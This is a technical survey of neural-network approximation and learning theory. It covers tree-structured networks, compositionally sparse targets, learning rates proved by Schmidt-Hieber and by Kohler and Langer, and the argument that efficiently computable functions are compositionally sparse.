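The constants $\lambda_j$ and the functions $\psi_i$ are the same for every $f$. Only $g$, a continuous function of one variable, depends on $f$. The network therefore only has to approximate functions of one variable.

The activation function $\phi$ makes this possible with very few units. For any continuous function $u$ on the unit interval and any error, there are numbers $a_1,a_2,a_3$ and a whole number $m$ such that

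$$a_1\phi(t-3)+a_2\phi(t+1)+a_3\phi(t+m)$$

approximates $u(t)$ within that error. The first two terms are straight lines on the interval, so the shape comes from the stretch of $\phi$ that begins at $m$. In other words, $\phi$ stores an endless list of shapes along its axis, and the bias $m$ selects one. The full network has $4d+3$ units in its second layer, each with $2d+1$ first-layer units of its own, and each first-layer unit reads one variable. With two inputs, that makes 66 units.

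This 66-unit network has infinite VC dimension, because any labelling of a finite set of points extends to a continuous function, which the network can approximate closely enough to reproduce the labels. So neither a tree structure nor a small number of units limits capacity by itself. Limiting the weights does limit capacity, because it also limits $m$ and leaves finitely many shapes to choose from. Pinkus calls the activation function "rather pathological" and does not advocate using it.

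### From capacity to a learning rate

To turn the covering bound into a guarantee about learning, Chui, Lin and Zhou consider regression with squared loss and labels between $-M$ and $M$. They choose the tree network with the lowest empirical risk on $n$ examples and cut off its output at $\pm M$. Let $f^*$ be the function with the lowest possible risk, and suppose that the metric entropy of the class is at most $V\ln(U/\varepsilon)$ for some constants $V$ and $U$. Then for any network $h$ in the class, the probability that the excess risk is greater than $\varepsilon+2\|h-f^*\|^2$ is at most

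$$\exp\Big(V\ln\frac{16UM}{\varepsilon}-\frac{3n\varepsilon}{512M^2}\Big)+\exp\Big(-\frac{3n\varepsilon^2}{16(3M+\|h\|_\infty)^2(6\|h-f^*\|^2+\varepsilon)}\Big).$$

Results of this form are called oracle inequalities because they compare the trained network with the best $h$, which only someone who knew the target could pick. The first term is the number of functions in a covering times a small probability of error for each, and it becomes small once $\varepsilon$ is well above $V\ln(n)/n$, up to constants. The second term involves only the network $h$, so capacity does not affect it.

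The constants are large. For the tree with 508 weights, if $B=508$, $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first term falls below 1 only with more than about 83 million examples. The inequality is therefore useful for understanding how fast the error falls, but not for estimating how much data a real network needs.

The rate also depends on the approximation error. Chui, Lin and Zhou assume that some tree network in the class comes within a constant times $A_L^{-\beta}$ of $f^*$. They do not derive $\beta$, which depends on the target. If $LA_L$ is of order $n^{1/(2\beta+1)}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess risk is at most

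$$C\,L^{2\beta}\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}\,\log n\,\log(3/\delta).$$

Ignoring logarithms, the estimation error is about $LA_L/n$, which equals $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ for this size of network. The squared approximation error $A_L^{-2\beta}$ is larger by a factor of $L^{2\beta}$, so deeper trees have a worse guarantee if $\beta$ stays the same. Part of this penalty comes from the choice of size. Choosing $A_L$ of order $(n/L)^{1/(2\beta+1)}$ balances the two errors and reduces the factor to $L^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, which is less than $L$.

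For general functions of $d$ variables with smoothness $\alpha$, $\beta$ is at best $\alpha/d$, and the formula becomes the minimax rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, which suffers from the curse of dimensionality. A tree improves on this rate only for targets with a larger $\beta$. For example, $\beta=1/10$ for functions of ten variables with bounded slope, but $\beta=1$ if the function also depends only on the distance from the origin. With a million examples and all other factors set to one, the bound is 0.1 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

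The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest empirical risk. *Deep Net Tree Structure* does not test this experimentally. Han, Yu and colleagues, in *Depth Selection for Deep ReLU Nets in Feature Extraction and Generalization*, prove near-optimal guarantees for ReLU networks of every depth above a threshold, under the same assumption. In their experiments, however, some depths did better than others. They attribute this to very deep networks having more local minima and flat regions, which make their empirical risk harder to minimise.

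### What tree networks can approximate

A small tree can detect whether an input lies in a given box. Suppose that each unit outputs 1 if its input is at least zero and 0 otherwise. For each of the $d$ variables $x_j$, one first-layer unit tests whether $x_j$ is above the lower edge of the box and another tests whether it is below the upper edge. All $2d$ units output 1 only when the input is inside the box, so a second-layer unit can detect this by outputting 1 when the sum of their outputs is at least $2d-\tfrac12$. In ten dimensions this takes 21 units.

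Pinkus notes that in two or more dimensions, no nonzero combination of the units in a single hidden layer vanishes outside a bounded region, because each unit gives the same output all along any line perpendicular to its weight vector.

The step function changes too abruptly for the covering theorem to apply. *Generalization and Expressivity for Deep Nets* (Lin, 2018) keeps it in the first layer but uses a smooth function in the second, and still obtains a finite bound on metric entropy. *Realization of spatial sparseness by deep ReLU nets with massive data* (Chui, Lin and colleagues, 2019) builds a detector from $4d+1$ ReLU units. Its output is exactly 1 in the box and exactly 0 beyond a margin of width $\tau$ around it. The weights grow like $1/\tau$, so a detector with a narrower margin belongs to a class with higher capacity.

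A grid of detectors, each multiplied by the value of the target in its box, approximates any continuous function. The number of boxes grows exponentially with $d$, but the method needs fewer detectors when the target is zero in most boxes. If the target has smoothness $\alpha$ and is nonzero in at most $s$ of $N^d$ equal cubes, Chui and colleagues show that the minimax rate is multiplied by $(s/N^d)^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$, up to logarithms. Their proof uses ReLU networks that need not be trees. For a target with $\alpha=1$ that is nonzero in one of 100 squares, the error is ten times smaller. But the learner must first find that square, so the result requires a sample size $n$ for which $n/\log n$ is at least of order $N^{2\alpha+2d}/s$, or a million in this example.

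The clearest gain is for radial functions, $f(x)=g(|x|^2)$, which depend only on the distance from the origin. *Deep Neural Networks for Rotation-Invariance Approximation and Learning* (Chui, Lin and Zhou, 2019) approximates them with a tree with $L=3$. The lowest groups approximately compute $|x|^2$, a sum of squares of single variables, and the upper two levels approximate the one-variable function $g$. If $g$ has smoothness $\alpha$, a tree with a number of weights proportional to $k$ achieves an error of order $k^{-\alpha}$, while the worst-case error of a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units is at least of order $k^{-\alpha/(d-1)}$. Empirical risk minimisation over the trees learns radial functions at the rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$, up to a logarithm, which is optimal and does not depend on $d$.

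In ten dimensions, with $\alpha=1$ and constants set to one, reaching an error of 0.01 requires $k=100$ for the tree and $10^{18}$ units for the single layer. The tree then has 176,952 free weights, which the theorem allows to be as large as $176{,}952^{912}$. The learning rate still holds because the metric entropy depends only on the logarithm of the largest weight, but the bound on metric entropy is hundreds of times larger than it would be for modest weights.

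*Construction of neural networks for realization of localized deep learning* (Chui, Lin and Zhou, 2018) constructs a network with three hidden layers for inputs on a smooth surface (a manifold) of dimension $d'$ inside $d$-dimensional space. The first layer maps a patch of the surface to $d'$ flat coordinates, and the other two find the small cube that contains the point and output the average label of the training examples in it. The excess risk is of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d')}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With $\alpha=1$, $d=1{,}024$ and $d'=4$, this expression equals 0.01 for a million examples, compared with 0.97 if $d'$ were replaced by $d$.

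This is weak evidence for sparse connections, because the first layer is far from sparse. It needs $(d+2)(d+1)$ units, about a million in this example, for each flat coordinate of each patch, and each unit is connected to all 1,024 inputs.

### What a given tree can compute

Since a unit in a tree feeds only one parent, the network must recompute any intermediate result used in several places. In the radial example, 909 units each need $|x|^2$, so the tree computes it 909 times. If the network could compute it once and send it to all of them, about 3,500 weights would be enough instead of 176,952.

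Any feedforward network can become a tree in this way. Farhoodi, Filom and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *On Functions Computed on Trees*. Starting from the top, it copies each unit once for every parent. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 10 units and one output expands from 30 hidden units to 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110. Restricting a network to a tree therefore makes it larger but rules out no function, as long as each input can enter the tree at many places.

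A tree that reads each input only once is much more limited. Farhoodi and colleagues study binary trees of this kind, in which every node can compute any function of two variables. With three inputs, such a tree computes

$$F(x,y,z)=g(f(x,y),z).$$

By the chain rule, the ratio of $\partial F/\partial x$ to $\partial F/\partial y$ equals the same ratio for $f$, so it cannot depend on $z$. Differentiating with respect to $z$ turns this into the condition

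$$\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x\,\partial z}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}=\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial y\,\partial z}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

The functions $x+y+z$ and $xyz$ satisfy this equation. For $xyz+x+y+z$, the left side is $y(xz+1)$ and the right side is $x(yz+1)$, which differ unless $x=y$. No tree that uses each input once can compute this function, however large the network at each node.

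For larger trees, the same condition must hold for every set of three inputs, where $z$ is the input that joins the other two last. Farhoodi and colleagues prove that these conditions are also sufficient near a given point if $F$ is analytic (equal to its Taylor series) and, for any two inputs that feed the same node, at least one partial derivative is nonzero at that point. Ten inputs give 120 conditions, but 36 of them generally imply the rest.

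If all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, a binary tree with $n$ inputs can compute exactly $(2\cdot6^n+8)/5$ functions. That is all 16 functions of two inputs, but only 88 of the 256 functions of three inputs and 520 of the 65,536 functions of four.

A tree network that uses each input once must also group its inputs in a way that suits the target function. For example, a tree that first combines $x$ with $y$ can compute $xy+z$, but one that first combines $x$ with $z$ cannot. In the second tree, the ratio of the output's partial derivatives with respect to $x$ and $z$ cannot depend on $y$, but for $xy+z$ this ratio equals $y$.

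## Targets composed of functions of few variables

No tree that uses each input once can compute $xyz+x+y+z$, but four steps with two inputs each are enough if an input can feed more than one step. The steps are $a=xy$, $b=x+y$, $c=z(a+1)$ and $b+c$. Compositional sparsity generalises this example. The target may depend on all of its variables, as long as every step of its computation takes few inputs.

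### The graph of a target

A directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop, describes the steps for computing the target. A node with no incoming arrows is an input variable. Every other node applies a function, called its constituent function, to the values from its incoming arrows and sends the result along its outgoing arrows. The one node with no outgoing arrows gives the value of the target.

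In *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, Poggio and Fraser (2024) call a target compositionally sparse if the number of nodes grows at most polynomially with the number of variables $d$, and no node has more than a fixed number of inputs. The definition only makes sense for a family of targets with growing $d$, such as detecting a car in larger and larger images, because any single function of eight variables satisfies it with one eight-input node. Poggio and Fraser argue that the definition includes every efficiently computable function, so the theorems below must also assume that each constituent function is smooth.

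The standard example has eight variables and seven nodes in a binary tree:

$$f(x)=h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),h_2(x_3,x_4)),\;h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),h_4(x_7,x_8))\big).$$

Unlike a target such as $h(x_1,x_2)$, which depends on few variables overall, this one depends on all eight. Only the individual steps are low-dimensional.

### Approximating node by node

*Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) approximates such a target with a network that has the same graph. Each node becomes a block, a small network with two inputs, one hidden layer of $Q$ units and one output. If the constituent function has $m$ bounded derivatives, a block can approximate it with an error of order $Q^{-m/2}$. The denominator in the exponent is 2 instead of 8 because the block has only two inputs.

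It remains to check that the errors do not build up too much on the way to the output. Suppose that every block has an error of at most $\delta$, and that changing both inputs of a constituent function by at most $\eta$ changes its value by at most $K\eta$. Let $E_k$ be the largest error at level $k$ of the tree. At the lowest level the inputs are exact, so $E_1\le\delta$. Higher up, a node should compute $h(u,v)$, but its block $P$ receives slightly wrong inputs $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$. By the triangle inequality,

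$$|h(u,v)-P(\tilde u,\tilde v)|\le|h(u,v)-h(\tilde u,\tilde v)|+|h(\tilde u,\tilde v)-P(\tilde u,\tilde v)|\le KE_{k-1}+\delta.$$

Applying this level by level gives $E_k\le(1+K+\dots+K^{k-1})\,\delta$. For a given tree, the final error is therefore at most a constant times $\delta$. Since the tree has $d-1$ nodes, the whole network reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ with a number of units of order

$$(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}.$$

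The last term in the triangle inequality compares $h$ and $P$ at the wrong inputs. Nobody knows in advance where these will fall, so each block must be accurate everywhere, not just on average. This is why Poggio and colleagues measure the maximum error. The wrong inputs must also stay in the region where the next block is accurate. Schmidt-Hieber ensures this by rescaling every intermediate value to lie between 0 and 1 and clipping each block's output to that range.

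For the eight-variable example, suppose the constituent functions are Lipschitz, meaning their slope is bounded ($m=1$). With all constants set to one, accuracy 0.1 requires $7\times0.1^{-2}=700$ units. Each unit has two input weights, a bias and an output weight, so the network has 2,800 weights. For an arbitrary Lipschitz function of eight variables, a network with one hidden layer needs $0.1^{-8}=10^8$ units, with ten weights each. The proof sketched above assumes smooth activation functions, but Poggio and colleagues derive the same orders of growth for ReLU networks and Lipschitz functions.

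Setting the constants to one hides the build-up of errors. If $K=1$, the three levels give a final error of up to $3\delta$, so each block must be three times as accurate and the network needs 6,300 units. If $K=2$, the final error can reach $7\delta$ and the network needs 34,300 units, still about 3,000 times fewer than $10^8$. In a binary tree, this factor grows only as a power of $d$, because the tree has $\log_2d$ levels and $K^{\log_2d}=d^{\log_2K}$. In a chain of $d$ steps, it could grow like $K^d$.

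For a general graph, Poggio and colleagues add up the cost of the nodes. If node $v$ has $d_v$ inputs and $m_v$ derivatives, the number of weights is of order

$$\sum_v\varepsilon^{-d_v/m_v}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the node with the largest ratio $d_v/m_v$ dominates the sum. A target usually has several graphs, and some give a smaller sum than others. For example, $|x^2-y^2|$ is a Lipschitz function of two variables, so treating it as a single node gives $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Splitting it into the polynomial $t=x^2-y^2$ and the one-variable function $|t|$ reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-1}$. The network's graph only has to contain the target's graph, because training can set the weights of extra connections to zero.

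### What the lower bound for shallow networks covers

The $10^8$ units are a worst case over all Lipschitz functions of eight variables. Compositional targets are a small subset of these functions and may not include the ones that need so many units. For example, the sum $s=x_1+\dots+x_8$ has a graph of seven additions, but a single hidden layer computes it exactly with two units, as $\sigma(s)-\sigma(-s)$. The theorem therefore compares a guarantee for compositional targets with one for all smooth targets. The informal restatement in *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) implies that a shallow network needs $\varepsilon^{-d}$ weights for any compositionally sparse target, which the lower bound does not prove.

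Proving a gap between shallow and deep networks requires a compositional target that shallow networks approximate badly. Poggio and colleagues consider targets $f_2(f_1(x))$, where $f_1$ takes all $d$ variables and $f_2$ takes one. They prove that with $N$ units, the worst-case error is at least of order $2^{-N/(d-1)}$ for a shallow network and at most of order $N^{-4/d}$ for a two-stage network. But for $d=8$, $N=100$ and constants set to one, the lower bound is 0.00005 and the upper bound is 0.1. Shallow networks could still be more accurate under these bounds, so the theorem doesn't establish a gap.

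Other results do establish a gap between deep and shallow networks. Poggio and colleagues cite Telgarsky's proof of an exponential gap, and the tent function illustrates how such gaps arise. This function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half, and three ReLU units compute it. Applying it ten times in a row produces a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces, which a network with ten layers of three units computes exactly. The zigzag has 1,023 kinks, and a single hidden layer of $N$ ReLU units produces at most $N$ kinks along a line, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units.

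This gap comes from repeated folding in one variable, not from high dimension. Poggio and colleagues cite examples by Eldan and Shamir for gaps that grow exponentially with $d$. Depth is therefore essential for some targets, but the general theorem does not identify which compositional targets these are.

### Learning a composed target from noisy data

Fewer weights should mean fewer training examples, and Schmidt-Hieber proves that they do. In his setting, each label is the value of the target plus normally distributed noise. The target is a composition of $q+1$ stages,

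$$f=g_q\circ g_{q-1}\circ\dots\circ g_0,$$

where stage $g_i$ consists of several functions, each with at most $t_i$ inputs and Hölder smoothness $\alpha_i$. In the eight-variable tree there are three stages, and every $t_i$ is 2.

The smoothness of a stage is not the whole story, because later stages can magnify its errors. If a later stage takes a square root, an error of 0.01 near zero becomes an error of 0.1. In general, a function with smoothness $\alpha\le1$ turns an error $\eta$ into an error of order $\eta^\alpha$. A function with $\alpha>1$ is still only Lipschitz in this respect, so it passes errors on in proportion and doesn't shrink them to a higher power. Schmidt-Hieber therefore defines the effective smoothness of stage $i$ as

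$$\alpha_i^*=\alpha_i\prod_{\ell=i+1}^{q}\min(\alpha_\ell,1).$$

The learning rate is that of the hardest stage:

$$\varphi_n=\max_i\,n^{-2\alpha_i^*/(2\alpha_i^*+t_i)}.$$

For example, suppose the output of a Lipschitz function of two variables is the input to a function of one variable. If the outer function is also Lipschitz, the inner one is harder to learn and the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. If the outer function is a square root, the effective smoothness of the inner function drops from 1 to 1/2, and the rate becomes $n^{-1/3}$. With a million examples and constants set to one, the squared error is 0.001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

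The theorem applies to ReLU networks with a depth of order $\log n$, at least of order $n\varphi_n$ units per layer, and all weights between −1 and 1. The crucial condition is sparsity. The number of nonzero weights must be of order $n\varphi_n\log n$, although they may be anywhere in the network. The network with the lowest empirical risk in this class then has an expected squared error of at most

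$$C\,\varphi_n\log^3n.$$

Schmidt-Hieber also covers training that does not reach the minimum empirical risk. If the expected empirical risk exceeds this minimum by much more than $\varphi_n\log^3n$, the squared error is of the same order as the excess. An estimator therefore reaches the rate if and only if it nearly minimises the empirical risk.

The proof balances approximation error against estimation error. A sparse network with about $N\log n$ nonzero weights approximates a constituent function of smoothness $\alpha$ and $t$ inputs with an error of order $N^{-\alpha/t}$. These errors propagate upward as in the tree, except that they may be raised to powers along the way. The estimation error is about $N/n$, as for smooth targets, ignoring factors that depend on depth and logarithms. For Lipschitz nodes with two inputs, the squared approximation error is of order $1/N$, which matches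 the estimation error at $N=\sqrt n$ and gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

In the eight-variable example, reaching a squared error of 0.01 therefore takes $n=10^4$ examples. Without the compositional structure, the minimax rate for Lipschitz functions of eight variables is $n^{-2/10}$, and reaching the same error takes $10^{10}$ examples.

| Lipschitz target in eight variables | Units for error 0.1 | Examples for squared error 0.01 |
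|---|---|---|
| No further structure | $10^8$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Binary tree of two-input nodes | 700 | $10^4$ |

These numbers ignore constants and logarithms, which are not small. At $n=10^4$, $\log^3 n$ is about 780. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that these factors are artifacts of the proof, but the theorem only gives the rate at which the error falls and can't predict the error at a given sample size.

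Schmidt-Hieber shows that no learning method can improve on this rate: the worst-case squared error is always at least of order $\varphi_n$, provided that no stage takes more inputs than there were values at any earlier stage. His proof puts a pattern of small bumps in the hardest stage. The earlier stages pass the inputs on unchanged, and the later ones flatten or preserve the differences between patterns as far as their smoothness permits. A method that did better than $\varphi_n$ could distinguish patterns that the data are insufficient to tell apart.

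A node with many inputs can still be easy to estimate if it is smooth enough. For an additive target $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, the final sum has $d$ inputs but infinitely many derivatives, so the one-variable functions determine the rate, $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$.

Some good statistical methods cannot exploit composition. Schmidt-Hieber considers targets $h(x_1+\dots+x_d)$, where $h$ is an unknown function with smoothness $\alpha\le1$. Neural networks learn these targets at the rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Estimators that add up wavelets have a worst-case error of at least order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, because they represent the target in fixed building blocks that are local in all $d$ variables. With eight variables, $\alpha=1$ and a million examples, the two expressions are 0.0001 and about 0.06.

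### The same rates with fully connected networks

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem seems to show that sparse connections are what make fast learning possible. For $10^4$ training examples, again with constants set to one, his networks have about 100 units per layer and 9 layers. Fully connected, they would have about 92,000 weights, far more than there are examples, but the theorem allows only about 920 to be nonzero.

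Kohler and Langer (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, prove that sparsity is not necessary. They minimise the empirical risk over all fully connected ReLU networks of a given width and depth, with no limit on the number of nonzero weights. For compositional targets whose constituent functions are at least Lipschitz, the expected squared error is at most

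$$C\,\log^6n\;\max_v\,n^{-2\alpha_v/(2\alpha_v+t_v)},$$

where node $v$ has smoothness $\alpha_v$ and $t_v$ inputs. Apart from the power of the logarithm, this is Schmidt-Hieber's rate. The depth is of order $\log n$, and the width is of order

$$\max_v\,n^{t_v/(2(2\alpha_v+t_v))}.$$

For Lipschitz nodes with two inputs, this width is $n^{1/4}$, or 10 units per layer for $10^4$ examples. A fully connected network with 10 units per layer and 9 layers has about 900 weights, the same number as the sparse network. Kohler and Langer limit capacity by making the network narrow instead of deleting connections from a wide one.

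It is hard to show that such a narrow network still approximates the target well. With 100 grid points, the usual construction places small networks side by side, which makes it at least 100 units wide and leaves most possible connections unused. A narrower network has to use a larger share of its possible connections.

Kohler and Langer achieve this with a lookup in two steps. For a Lipschitz node with two inputs, they divide the input square into $M^2$ coarse squares, and each of these into $M^2$ fine squares. Assigning one value to each fine square approximates the function with an error of order $M^{-2}$, but the network must store $M^4$ values. It does so as follows:

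1. About $M^2$ units detect which coarse square contains the input. One of them outputs 1 and the others 0.
2. The next layer multiplies these outputs by a matrix with $M^2$ rows and $M^2$ columns. The column for each coarse square lists the values for its $M^2$ fine squares, so the layer outputs the list for the right coarse square.
3. Further units detect the position of the fine square within the coarse one and select the matching value from the list.

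Storing all $M^4$ values takes two layers of about $M^2$ units and uses every connection between them. In the example, $M^2=10$, so a 10 by 10 matrix stores 100 values and the error is about 0.1. For smoother functions, the network stores derivatives and computes a Taylor polynomial from them. ReLU units can't jump from 0 to 1, so detection is unreliable near the edges of the squares. Kohler and Langer solve this by combining several shifted grids.

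They also prove the same rate for networks of fixed width, with a depth of order $n^{1/4}\log n$ in the example. Such a network has far fewer weights but many more layers. The VC bound of Bartlett and colleagues depends mainly on the product of the two, which is the same for all three designs:

| $n=10^4$, constants set to one | Sparse | Fully connected, wide | Fully connected, deep |
|---|---|---|---|
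| Units per layer | 100 | 10 | fixed |
| Layers | 9 | 9 | 92 |
| Nonzero weights, at most | 920 | 920 | 92 |
| Weights times layers | 8,500 | 8,500 | 8,500 |

The rate therefore depends on total capacity, not on how the designer limits it. The value in the last row is nearly as large as the number of examples, which again shows how much the logarithmic factors matter at this sample size.

Langer (2018), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network*, extends the result to the sigmoid activation function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. In this version, the depth doesn't grow with the number of examples, and is 27 layers for three stages of two-input Lipschitz nodes. The width grows as before, and the weights may be as large as a fixed power of $n$.

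### Sharper rates

A careless conversion from sparse to fully connected networks loses the optimal rate. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, identifies such a loss in an earlier theorem by Farrell and co-authors. They converted a sparse network into a fully connected one whose width was about the sparse network's total number of weights, which squared the number of weights. For targets with smoothness $\alpha$ in $d$ variables, the resulting rate was $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+d)}$ instead of $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. At that rate, learning a Lipschitz function of two variables to a squared error of 0.01 takes $10^6$ examples instead of $10^4$.

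Tang rearranges the approximating network so that its width is only about the square root of the number of weights. Filling in the missing connections then increases the number of weights by at most a constant factor, which restores the optimal rate up to a factor of $\log^4n$. The bound holds with high probability, allows weights of any size and applies to many loss functions besides squared error. Tang also uses the narrower networks for compositional targets.

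Ou and Bölcskei use their matching bounds on metric entropy to remove a factor of $\log^6n$ from the best earlier rate for learning Lipschitz functions with deep networks, which makes the rate optimal. At $n=10^4$, that factor is about 610,000. Tang reports that Liu and co-authors had already obtained a rate without logarithms for fully connected ReLU networks in 2022, but only under additional assumptions about the input distribution. These improvements concern smooth targets in general, and they reduce the logarithmic factors without changing the exponent.

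### What sparse connections still save

Since fully connected networks reach the same rate, the remaining advantages of sparse connections must lie in what the rate leaves out.

The theorems treat $d$ as fixed, so the constant $C$ includes the effect of the number of nodes. Suppose that each node of a binary tree needs a block of width $r$. A network that follows the tree connects units only within a block and between a block and its parent. A fully connected network of constant width must be wide enough for all the blocks at the lowest level, and it also connects units in unrelated blocks. With eight inputs, it has $3\times(4r)^2=48r^2$ weights for every $7r^2$ in the tree, about 7 times as many. With 1,024 inputs, it has about 2,600 times as many. Both networks have the same depth, so the bound on the estimation error grows by about the same factor.

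This compares upper bounds, and a trained network may do much better than its bound. The constants in the proofs are also very large. For one Lipschitz node with two inputs and 10,000 examples, Schmidt-Hieber's construction allows up to 289 million nonzero weights, where the simplified count gives about 900. Kohler and Langer's construction for the eight-variable tree needs about 41,000 units per layer instead of 10, or 1.7 billion weights between two layers. Neither construction was optimised for small constants, so the bounds don't show which kind of network would learn better from 10,000 examples.

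A designer who knows the target's graph can build it into the network and obtain the smaller constant. Schmidt-Hieber's class counts only nonzero weights, so absent connections between unrelated blocks do not add to the count, but training must then find a suitable pattern of connections. Fully connected networks avoid this search, and Kohler and Langer stress that a few lines of code in standard software are enough to set one up. They also note that pruning, which deletes connections from a large network during training, requires a lot of computation because the network starts out large.

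**Computation.** All these theorems require coming close to minimising the empirical risk, which a practical algorithm may not be able to do even with enough examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and co-authors about Boolean circuits, which compute their output in a series of simple logical steps and are therefore compositionally sparse. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of polynomial size from examples.

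Knowing the graph may make training easier, because there is less left to learn. Poggio and Fraser conjecture that stochastic gradient descent can find a good solution if the network already has the target's graph. They consider it an open question whether training can discover the graph from data.

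## The argument that efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse

The theorems on composed targets assume that the target has a graph whose nodes each take few inputs. Tomaso Poggio and his co-authors argue that practically every target satisfies this assumption, because every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has such a graph. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of input bits.

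*How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, 2023) gives an early proof, suggested by Eran Malach, that efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse. Poggio and Fraser state this result as a theorem. In *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*, Poggio and Xu (2025) concede that some earlier statements "may have been imprecise and thus potentially misleading". Danhofer and colleagues then prove the theorem for functions of bits. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) restates it for real-valued functions at finite precision.

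### From a program to a sparse network

The proof has four steps:

1. Fix the precision. Write each input with $n$ binary digits and the output with $m$, so that the target maps bits to bits. By assumption, a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time) computes this map in polynomial time.
2. Unroll the machine in time. What a cell contains after one step depends only on that cell, its neighbours and the machine's internal state. A layer of small, identical pieces of logic can therefore carry out one step. With a more economical construction, a Boolean circuit of order $T\log T$ gates reproduces $T$ steps.
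3. Limit the fan-in. A binary tree of $k-1$ two-input AND gates replaces an AND gate with $k$ inputs, and OR gates work the same way.
4. Replace each gate by a small network. For inputs 0 and 1, $\sigma(u+v-1)$ computes AND, $\sigma(u+v)-\sigma(u+v-1)$ computes OR, and $1-u$ computes NOT.

The resulting network has polynomial size and depth, and each unit takes input from only a few others. Its output is within $2^{-m}$ of the target at every point of the $n$-digit grid. If the target's slope is at most $K$, rounding other inputs to the grid adds an error of at most $K2^{-n}$.

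One example is the parity of eight bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A Turing machine can read the bits in order and store only whether the count of ones so far is odd. It updates this stored value with each bit by an exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when its two inputs differ. Unrolling the machine gives a chain of seven XOR gates. Since grouping doesn't matter for XOR, a binary tree of seven gates, with the same graph as the earlier eight-variable example, also computes parity.

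Two ReLU units compute XOR as $\sigma(u+v)-2\sigma(u+v-1)$, which equals 0, 1 and 0 when $u+v$ is 0, 1 and 2. The tree therefore needs 14 units, in hidden layers of 8, 4 and 2. It has 42 connections, compared with 106 if the same layers were fully connected. For 1,024 bits, the tree has 6,138 connections, compared with about 1.7 million.

Poggio uses a similar example, the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_8$, to argue that depth is necessary, stating that a network with one hidden layer would need exponentially many units. But for inputs of 1 and −1 the product is parity in another notation, and parity depends only on the number of ones, $s$. Eight units $\sigma(s),\sigma(s-1),\dots,\sigma(s-7)$ with output weights $1,-2,2,-2,\dots$ give 0 when $s$ is even and 1 when $s$ is odd. One hidden layer of $d$ units is thus enough for $d$ bits. For 1,024 bits, this network has about a million connections.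 The deep tree has far fewer, but the saving is not exponential.

### Bits and smooth functions

The approximation theorems for composed targets keep the graph fixed while the error shrinks, and they need a fixed bound on the slopes of the constituent functions. The circuit construction provides neither a fixed graph nor a fixed slope bound. Each precision has its own circuit, and higher precision generally requires a larger one. Poggio therefore changes the definition of compositional sparsity to let the number of nodes grow with the number of digits, whereas Poggio and Fraser let it grow only with the number of variables.

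The values inside a circuit also need not vary smoothly with the input, even if the target does. For example, suppose the target is $f(x)=x$ and $x$ has eight binary digits. Increasing $x$ from 127/256 to 128/256 changes its binary form from 0.01111111 to 0.10000000, which flips every digit. A circuit that computes $f$ by passing the digits along therefore has intermediate values that jump, even though $f$ is smooth. A ReLU network can't extract the digits exactly from $x$, because its output is continuous, so the network in the proof takes the digits as its input.

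In the 2023 paper, Poggio requires smoothness but treats having a smooth target as equivalent to having smooth constituent functions, which the digit example contradicts. His draft *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) separates a "safe discrete-grid result" from a "conditional continuous result".

One could make the gates smooth, for instance by extending XOR to $u+v-2uv$, but near the corners this function can almost double an error that affects both inputs. With $K=2$, the earlier error bound allows a final error 7 times that of one block for the parity tree, and more than $10^{30}$ times for a circuit with 100 levels. At the usual approximation rates, blocks accurate enough to offset this second factor would be impossibly large.

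The proof avoids the problem because its signals are always 0 or 1, and the ReLU gates are exact on such signals. Even if small errors occurred, the function $\sigma(2u-\tfrac12)-\sigma(2u-\tfrac32)$ would remove them, since it sends everything below 1/4 to 0 and everything above 3/4 to 1. A small network therefore exists, but it is a digital circuit built from ReLUs, and its existence doesn't imply the learning rates for smooth composed targets.

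Poggio and Fraser also claim the converse, that compositionally sparse functions are efficiently computable, but this requires at least an efficient way to generate the circuit for each $d$. For example, take a list of yes-or-no questions such that no algorithm can answer the $d$th question in time polynomial in $d$. Let $f_d$ be the constant function 1 if the answer to the $d$th question is yes, and 0 if it is no. Every $f_d$ is compositionally sparse because it is constant, yet no efficient algorithm computes the family.

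### What a short circuit tells the learner

Knowing that some short circuit computes the target does reduce the number of examples needed. In a circuit of $s$ two-input gates, each gate is one of 16 functions and takes each input from one of at most $d+s$ places, so there are at most $(16(d+s)^2)^s$ such circuits. For $d=1{,}024$ and $s=1{,}023$, which is enough for parity, the natural logarithm of this number is about 18,400. By the earlier bound for finite classes, about 920,000 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that every circuit of this size that fits them all has an error rate of at most 10%.

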